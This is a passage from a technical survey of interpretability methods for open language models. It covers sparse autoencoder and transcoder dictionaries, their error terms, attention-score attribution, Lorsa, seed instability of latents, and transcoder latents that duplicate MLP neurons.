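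The researchers then changed the planning latents in the models. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of "an" in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five sharply raised that probability in cases where a model had failed, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often got these cases wrong. Multiplying random latents did not help. The changes had little effect on prompts that needed "a", presumably because models choose it by default.

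Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" latents happen to promote "an" directly, by repeating the changes while holding all other latents fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other latents, which is consistent with the graph. This is strong evidence for planning one word ahead. On rhyming couplets, where planning would have to cover a whole line, the larger models often found a rhyme but showed little sign of shaping the line to lead up to it.

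There seems to be no study of planning on this scale for Gemma or Llama. The closest result on Llama is about grammar. Lindsey and colleagues describe work by Hanna and Mueller on how Llama 3.2 1B processes fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. The transcoder circuits contained latents that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing these latents altered how the model continued the fragment.

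## Computation the dictionaries leave out

An attribution graph has two obvious gaps. Tracing stops at the error terms, and the graph copies attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Other omissions are harder to notice. A dictionary may break up a feature that doesn't fit a single direction, and it may work poorly on tokens, languages or images missing from its training data.

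### What the error term contains

An error term is specific to one token of one prompt. Unlike a latent, it has no label and no list of other texts that activate it. If it contained only features that the dictionary had no room for, wider dictionaries would eventually remove it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma Scope and Llama Scope in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected activations from 300 passages, skipping the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The maps explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on new tokens.

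A missing feature would produce this kind of predictable error. If the dictionary has no latent for a unit vector $d$, the error contains the activation's component along $d$, $(x \cdot d)\,d$, which is a linear function of $x$. Shrinkage would also produce predictable error, and Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. But if shrinkage explained the predictable error, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

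Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error. If the linear map explains a share $R^2$ of the error, then approximately

$$FVU_{nonlinear} = FVU \times (1 - R^2)$$

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the error that the linear map could predict but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. For example, suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and the map explains half of the error, so the nonlinear part is 0.10. If a wider SAE lowers the FVU to 0.15 but the map now explains only a third of the error, the nonlinear part is still 0.10. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall a little with width. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error.

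The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary, where the two parts were about the same size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left more of the variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the other SAE), and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability.

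A test based on squared length showed a clearer difference. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength when present, a linear function of the model's activation can predict the vector's squared length. This worked almost perfectly for whole activations and notably less well for the nonlinear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error is not just a collection of features that don't yet have latents, though it does not show what the error is instead.

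The researchers tried two remedies:

- They kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so poor encoding is probably not its main cause.
- They predicted the error from SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. This explained 6% to 10% of the total error, which would let a researcher trace a small part of an error term further back.

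They also suggest adding a dense channel to the SAE for directions that it persistently fails to learn. Like the linear shortcut in a skip transcoder, this channel would improve reconstruction without adding any latents.

### Whether the errors are worse than noise

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. It is less clear whether SAE errors do more damage than other changes of the same size.

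An early experiment by Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random vectors of equal length. But a random vector is a weak comparison, because it spreads its length evenly over all directions, including many in which real activations hardly vary. Later experiments instead used random changes that resemble the difference between two real activations, and found that SAE errors did no more damage than these.

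One of these was Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which scaled SAE errors to different lengths and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Errors from ordinary SAEs had about the same effect as the better-matched random changes. Errors from SAEs trained on the model's predictions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. The small effect at shorter lengths makes sense, since the training favors errors that barely change those predictions.

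*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the milder view. The researchers gradually moved one activation either towards a second activation or towards the SAE's reconstruction of the second. The model's output changed sharply at nearly the same point in both cases, slightly later for the reconstruction. At least in GPT-2, ordinary SAE errors therefore look like a moderate loss of information rather than a special kind of damage. The larger problem for circuit tracing is that nobody can interpret these errors.

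### Why one token attends to another

A dictionary trained on attention outputs describes the information that attention heads move to a token, but it doesn't show why the heads move that information from one earlier token rather than another.

An attention head decides this by comparing the current token, called the query, with the current and each earlier token, called the keys. In the simplest kind of attention, the score for a query vector $x_q$ and a key vector $x_k$ is

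$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where the matrix $W_{QK}$ is part of the head's weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all the keys into attention weights that add up to 1.

The score depends on both tokens at once, so a latent on one token has no fixed effect on it. Only pairs of latents do. If the query vector is a sum of latents with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and the key vector is a sum with activations $b_j$ and directions $d_j$, the score becomes

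$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

For example, suppose the query has a "first name" latent with activation 2, the key has a "title before a name" latent with activation 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either latent is inactive, the pair adds nothing. With 50 active latents on each token, there are 2,500 pairs, which a researcher can sort by the size of their contribution.

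Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The earlier type of attribution graph had an edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which showed only that the model copied the name. The pairs showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for names of aunts and uncles from these heads' keys, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

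In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the attention heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" latents. Moving those latents to a wrong option changed the model's answer. But error terms obscured much of the earlier computation that identified the correct option.

In the most surprising case, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow and found one set of heads that attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another that does so when it doesn't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph would have missed this mechanism, because the matching and non-matching cases differed mainly in which heads carried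 the information.

The method explains scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. If one token has a score of 3 and the only other token has a score of 0, the first gets 95% of the attention. If the other token has a score of 4, the first gets 27%, although its own score and the pairs that produce it are the same. Kamath and colleagues can also inspect the other token's pairs, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Many models, including Gemma and Llama, also adjust the comparison for the distance between the tokens, so a pair's weights vary with distance.

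Linking the scores to a graph is a further difficulty. Information can pass through several heads between two distant latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads, and information can also bypass them all, so five layers allow

$$33^5 \approx 39 \text{ million}$$

routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using residual-stream SAEs at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. The price is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt in question. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both have the necessary SAEs, so a researcher could apply the method to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B or Llama-3.1-8B without training anything new.

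Some methods explain attention without a dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a few small, interpretable subspaces. A head gives a high score when the query and key match within one of them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes ACC++, which uses a single run of the model to find the signals that cause attention between two tokens. These methods avoid the dictionaries' errors, but they don't produce a searchable list for finding the same signal elsewhere.

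### Replacing the attention heads

A single attention head can perform several unrelated functions, and several heads can share one function. This is called attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. This superposition makes a head's attention pattern hard to interpret even when the head's attention scores are known.

The group behind Llama Scope built a sparse replacement for attention to deal with this. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It receives the same input as an attention sublayer and learns to predict its output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active on each token. Each small head can write in only one direction. Its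 activation on token $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $v_j$ is a single number that the head reads from token $j$. The sum therefore shows how much each earlier token contributed.

For example, on the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads do the same for 62. A dictionary on the attention output could show that this information had arrived, but Lorsa also shows which token it came from.

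In an automated comparison on the small model Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE latents. They scored higher in 6 of 24 tests, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to computation spread over several of the original attention heads, which is good evidence that attention superposition happens in practice.

Lorsa still only partly explains why one token attends to another. For Llama, groups of 128 Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights, because giving each head its own small set made the predictions much worse. Each layer therefore has only 256 distinct ways of choosing tokens. Most of the heads are inactive, a problem that also affects attention SAEs. OpenMOSS's software page, *Llamascopium*, attributes this to attention outputs occupying relatively few dimensions. Lorsa's errors resemble those of SAEs trained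 on the same layer, so both methods may be missing the same things.

In February 2026, the group combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model, which has a sparse substitute for every attention and MLP sublayer. The substitutes still introduce some error. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B. Each graph has separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows which pairs of query and key latents made it attend to a particular token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets people browse the attention units, with 16,000 per layer and 64 active at a time. This replacement model is the closest thing so far to a dictionary for the whole computation, but the three suites don't cover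 Qwen3-1.7B.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead replaces the model's weight matrices, in both attention and MLPs, with sparse factors. The query and key units it finds are parts of these replacement weights, so the method does not have to hold any part of the attention pattern fixed.

### Features that do not fit one direction

An SAE latent adds a positive amount of one direction. This suits a property that varies in degree, but not a cyclic one. In earlier work, Engels et al. found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

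Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. An SAE could learn one latent per day and reconstruct each day perfectly. The list of latents would not show that the days have an order, or that moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. That information would be only in the angles between the latents. The SAE could instead learn four latents, one for each direction along the circle's two axes. Any point on the circle would then need at most two active latents, but each latent would respond to an odd mixture of days.

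A quantity that can take any value on the circle is harder still. If the SAE has $n$ evenly spaced latents and uses one at a time, the squared error can be as large as

$$\sin^2(\pi/n)$$

of the squared length. This is 19% with 7 latents and 2.4% with 20. The dictionary can therefore represent the circle quite accurately, but only by cutting it into many pieces. Lieberum and colleagues list a more efficient way of capturing circular features as an open problem. For now, a researcher who suspects one has to study a group of latents together.

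Some structure may not fit into any small set of directions. Engels and colleagues mention "onion-like" representations that no linear subspace contains, in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. Nobody knows how common such features are in language models. Lieberum and colleagues listed the search for them as an open problem in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues listed it again for Gemma Scope 2.

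Features can also extend over many tokens. An SAE encodes each token separately, so a topic that lasts for a paragraph appears as hundreds of unconnected activations of one latent. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found Lorsa heads that carry a topic, such as the presidency, from a few keywords to all the later tokens in a sentence. These heads show how the model keeps the topic active, which the repeated SAE activations do not. A fact that the model stores partly on one token and partly on another would still have no entry of its own in any of the three suites.

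Computation can be spread over layers in a similar way. Suppose four MLPs each write a vector of length 0.25 in the same direction, which together make a feature of length 1. At each layer, a latent for this direction would reduce the squared error by

$$0.25^2 = 0.0625.$$

If each active latent adds a penalty of 0.1, none of the four dictionaries will use one for this feature, and the feature ends up in all four error terms. A single latent that writes to all four layers would reduce the total error by 0.25. In Gemma Scope 2 its penalty would still be 0.1, so training would favour it. This is the main argument for crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, although the same incentive can lead a cross-layer transcoder to skip steps that the model actually performs. Attention may also spread features across layers, and Lorsa can't detect this because it covers one layer at a time.

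### Tokens, text and images missing from training

Gemma Scope trained its SAEs without the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or serve as padding. The first token is the most important omission because many attention heads attend heavily to it, a pattern known as an attention sink. Attention to the first token leaves less for the other tokens, which affects what information the head brings in. But an SAE trained without this token can't be trusted to describe it, and neither can the pairs of latents used to explain its attention scores. Lieberum and colleagues also left out the marker that opens the user's turn when training the chat SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. That marker's vectors are much longer than usual and are the same in every document.

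Rare concepts are in the training text but may not occur often enough for an SAE to learn them. Gemma Scope's narrowest SAEs saw 4 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 4,000 times, and one that occurs once in 100 million about 40 times. A latent for the rarer concept would also improve the average reconstruction very little, so training is more likely to use that latent for something common. In its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that how often a concept occurs is a good predictor of whether an SAE of a given size has a latent for it. Wider dictionaries help, but a researcher interested in an obscure subject would probably do better to train an existing SAE further on text about it.

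The same applies to languages with little training text. Gemma Scope's poor results on Europarl and the latents that missed Serbian in Gemma 3 are consistent with this, although the model itself may also represent those languages less well. Comparing the SAE with a linear probe in each language would help separate the two explanations.

Images are a larger gap. The 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 accept images, which a separate network turns into vectors for the language model. Gemma Scope 2 has no dictionary for that network, and McDougall and colleagues trained its other dictionaries on text alone. A text-trained latent for dogs may also respond to a picture of a dog, but this needs testing for each latent, and purely visual features such as a texture may have no latent at all. For *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers didn't rely on text-trained latents.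 They trained new transcoders on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B with a dataset chosen for the purpose, then built attribution graphs and had human experts interpret them. Anyone studying how Gemma 3 handles images will probably need to do something similar.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The models in the three suites have one MLP in each layer. Many newer models, including Llama 4, instead have a set of smaller MLPs called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The output is

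$$y = \sum_{e \in \text{chosen}} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $E_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ is the weight that the router gives it.

A single transcoder can learn to predict $y$, but its latents don't show which experts produced it. Two similar tokens may go to different experts, so the function the transcoder has to approximate can jump. A separate transcoder for each expert would match the model's structure more closely, but would need more data. If each token uses 4 of 64 experts, the average expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens.

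Neither kind of transcoder explains how the router chooses experts. This choice may be easier to analyze than attention, because a typical router scores each expert with a linear function of the current token. Each latent's contribution to the score can therefore be calculated separately, without considering pairs of latents. As with attention, however, the result also depends on the competing scores, here those of the other experts. The cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model, shows that transcoders can be trained on such models, but not that their latents follow the division into experts.

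### A tally for one layer

Layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B is a good place to check what the dictionaries cover, because Llama Scope has a transcoder and dictionaries at all three sites there, and Lorsa also covers the layer. The table shows a token's path through the layer.

| Part of the layer | In Llama Scope | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream arriving from layer 14 | dictionary and error term | – |
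| Rescaling of the stream before attention and the MLP | nothing | hold it fixed for one prompt |
| Attention scores | nothing | pairs of latents from layer 14 |
| Competition between tokens for attention | nothing | inspect the rivals' scores |
| What the heads write | dictionary and error term | Lorsa, to show the source tokens |
| Stream between attention and the MLP | no SAE, but the transcoder reads it | – |
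| The MLP's computation | transcoder and error term | – |
| The MLP's output | dictionary and error term | – |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | dictionary and error term | – |
| Features that the dictionaries failed to learn | error term only | wider or denser dictionaries, for some |
| Anything on the first token | nothing reliable | – |

For a prompt of 100 tokens, the layer's four narrower dictionaries describe 99 tokens with about 50 latents each. That makes

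$$99 \times 4 \times 50 = 19{,}800$$

latent activations, most of which a researcher could look up. There are also $99 \times 4 = 396$ error vectors of 4,096 numbers each, with no entries to look up. The 32 attention heads produce

$$32 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 161{,}600$$

attention weights, and Llama Scope explains none of them. Most of these weights are probably close to zero and unimportant. But on a prompt like the multiple-choice question, the few large ones decide the answer.

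## Whether the latents are the model's own units

A researcher can learn about Llama from a latent only if the latent reflects the model and not an accident of the dictionary's training. If the latents are the model's own units, they should stay much the same when someone retrains the dictionary from different starting weights or makes it wider. They should also differ clearly from latents learned from an untrained model. Dictionaries do poorly on most of these tests, to varying degrees.

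### Retraining from a different start

Training begins from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

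Only 42% of the latents were shared. The two dictionaries together therefore contain about

$$32{,}768 \times (2 - 0.42) \approx 51{,}800$$

distinct latents, and further runs kept adding more. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131K latents, two runs shared just 30%.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second dictionary could easily have concluded that the model has no such feature.

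In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap fell with wider dictionaries or more active latents and rose with longer training. Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent in one SAE had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in about 75% of the other 95. They then compared types of SAE, calling a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

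| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than 42%, but they come from an easier test, which compared only decoder directions, used a narrower dictionary, and let several latents share a match. More training did not eliminate the instability. The share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, which is more tokens than Gemma Scope's narrower SAEs received.

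The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so it has no runs from different seeds to compare. The shared seed also casts some doubt on attempts to match latents between layers. If two latents in neighbouring layers each keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the same starting direction and otherwise have nothing in common, their similarity to each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they will look like one persistent feature. Paulo and Belrose think that Balagansky and colleagues probably succeeded in matching Gemma Scope's layers because of the shared seed. Gemma Scope 2 has a few repeated runs that allow a comparison between seeds.

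### Different directions in the same space

If a latent in one dictionary has no match in a second, the second may lack what that latent represents, or it may represent the same information with different directions. Suppose part of the activation can lie anywhere in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another with the same three rotated by 60 degrees. No latent in the first would then have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the second, although both cover the plane equally well.

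Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of each SAE lay mostly within a limited set of directions, and the set from one run approximated the set from another well. To check that this could cause instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions reappeared in nearly every SAE, but the other 20, which all lay in one plane, reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

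The experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable latents, but it does not show that all the unstable latents in GPT-2 arise this way. The result fits the earlier example of the days of the week, which a model may arrange in a circle. In that case, the circle would be the model's own structure, and the latents would be one of many ways to divide it.

Unstable latents also matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four random unstable latents from the reconstruction for every random stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Labels for unstable latents tended to describe spelling, such as the letters "wr" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these labels, compared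 with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

This suggests a way to build a more reliable list of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-copies, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were slightly easier to label. The drawback is that the method requires training several dictionaries at each site. For a whole suite, this would multiply the cost of training, which was already the main expense.

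### Changing the width

The set of latents also changes with the dictionary's width, so recurring across seeds would not be enough to show that latents are the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of latents canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no latent breaks down into simpler ones). It presents evidence that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and that wide ones are not atomic.

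Some evidence on completeness comes from comparing two very small SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. The wider SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latent in the narrower SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On tokens where the "make sure" latent was active, squared error was higher than elsewhere by 0.29 in the wider SAE and by 0.59 in the narrower one. The narrower SAE had therefore lost information that the wider one kept. The example of Llama Scope's Brexit latent lacked this comparison of errors. A similar pattern held on average for 657 latents with no close counterpart.

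To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of the 49,152 directions by combining about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

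The result is suggestive, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Finding meaningful parts in a direction also doesn't show that the model uses those parts separately. The two experiments do show that no dictionary width is the right one. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. They used Gemma Scope only to compare widths, not to break up latents.

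### Latents with unexplained gaps

Absorption can make a latent misrepresent the model even if the latent recurs and has an accurate label. For example, the latent for female words did not activate on "Lily". Suppose the model represents "begins with L" as a direction $u$ and "lion" as a perpendicular direction $v$, both of length 1. With absorption, the SAE's lion latent points along $u + v$, and its "begins with L" latent does not activate on "lion".

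David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and devised a test for it based on first letters, which Karvonen and colleagues extended for *SAEBench*. In their illustration, a latent for words that begin with S is active on 95% of such words, and its label doesn't indicate which 5% it misses. The model still represents the first letter of the missed words, and removing the latent would not remove that information where another latent had absorbed it.

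Retraining may not reveal the problem. In the example, the absorbing latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with a pure lion latent, so they would count as the same latent under the usual threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason why runs with different seeds learn different latents. Lower L0 and longer training both make absorption worse, but they increase the overlap between runs.

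### Comparisons with random models and random latents

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. (The untrained SAE in the earlier comparison of label scores was a random dictionary applied to a normal language model.) Many of the latents still got labels with high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random models in 2025.

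A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a dictionary can find latents for particular words and groups of words. The labels for these latents may be accurate, but the latents reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. A good label score therefore can't show that a latent is one of the model's own units. Retraining did distinguish the two networks, since the real GPT-2 had many stable latents and the random one had few across a wide range of similarity thresholds.

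Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the language model unchanged and made part of the dictionary random. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE normally. Another froze the encoder directions instead. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. They tested these versions on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B.

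| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of labelling | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for the benchmarks, which should score a dictionary higher when it finds the right directions, but the gaps are weaker evidence that normal SAEs learn nothing. A soft-frozen latent with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that start, so it is less constrained than "random" suggests. Even with a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn which texts should activate each latent.

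Korznikov and colleagues also tested normal SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs' width and L0 (20) matched the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, every type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the types used in Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. These results may be too pessimistic for real models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere with each other much more than 100 active latents do in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

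### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) reported that many of the most active latents in transcoders are copies of the MLP's neurons. The study followed up work by Arora and colleagues, who had found that circuits made of plain neurons can be as sparse and faithful as those made of learned latents.

Gemma and Llama use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input directions, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$. Its activation is

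$$a = \sigma(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{up} \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the neuron may mean something different in each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count every neuron twice, once for each sign. They show that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one input direction, $w_{up} + w_{gate}$ for positive activations and $w_{up} - w_{gate}$ for negative ones. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, which makes 20,480 of these sign-split neurons.

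A transcoder latent is a neuron feature if its encoder direction closely matches one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder direction closely matches the same neuron's output direction. The threshold for a close match is usually a cosine similarity of 0.7, and sometimes 0.6. In Gemma 3 4B, the best of 20,480 chance matches would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so chance can't explain a match at either threshold.

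The study covers 13 open transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope. The table shows some results at the 0.7 threshold, averaged over the layers in each half of the model.

| Transcoder | Share of dictionary, later half | Share of active latents, earlier half | Share of active latents, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, low L0 | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B, low L0 | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
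| Gemma 3 4B, high L0 | 11.2% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B, low L0 | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B, low L0 | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. In the later layers, their share of active latents ranged from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and was at least half in seven of them. At a single layer two thirds of the way up, with the looser threshold, the range was 38% to 83%, so whether they account for most late activity depends on the layers and threshold used.

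The share of the dictionary in the Gemma 3 models is roughly what one latent per sign-split neuron would give. The 27B model has 21,504 neurons per layer and 262,144 latents, so two latents per neuron, one for each sign, would make up 16.4% of the dictionary, close to the measured 17.7%.

### Whether the other latents match the MLP

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output well on ordinary text and still be wrong about how the output would change if the input changed. Circuit tracing needs the second kind of accuracy. To test it, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on each output number. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents,

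$$J = \sum_{f\ \mathrm{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are a latent's encoder and decoder directions. One can therefore calculate it for any subset of the latents and compare it with the MLP's own.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3 for the whole Gemma Scope 2 transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining features. In later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons usually matched the Jacobian better than the transcoder did.

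Part of this follows from the definition, since a latent with nearly the same input and output directions as a neuron must resemble that neuron's part of the Jacobian. The more important finding is that the other latents, about half of the active ones, contribute so little. They could have matched the MLP by combining several neurons, but mostly did not. The test covers only very small changes, so it does not directly measure the effect of larger ones, such as switching a latent off.

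Retraining gave a similar result. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders at the same layer that differed only in their seed.

| Width | Latents that recur | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 131K | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 262K | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. In a dictionary with a million entries, a second run also found about 22,000, hardly more than the 20,480 sign-split neurons available without training a dictionary. Although the totals are close, fewer than half of the 22,000 were neuron features, so other latents also recur.

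JumpReLU transcoders, the type in the Gemma suites, have many stable latents besides neuron features. At a width of 262K, about 67,000 latents recurred, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other latents, at least 54,000 of them, which don't correspond to single neurons. The claim that only neuron features are reliable is therefore well supported for TopK transcoders but doubtful for JumpReLU ones until someone explains these latents.

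The same contrast appears in how far latents move during training. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder directions of neuron features became almost unrelated to their random starting directions, while those of the other latents kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. Many of these other latents therefore still partly reflect their starting weights. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active latents of both kinds moved far from where they started.

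### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Feucht and colleagues had already traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons at layer 18, so addition is a good test of what a transcoder does with a known mechanism. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Llama Scope's wider transcoder for latents that write to the same small set of output directions and found 87. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, nearly as far as zeroing the neurons did.

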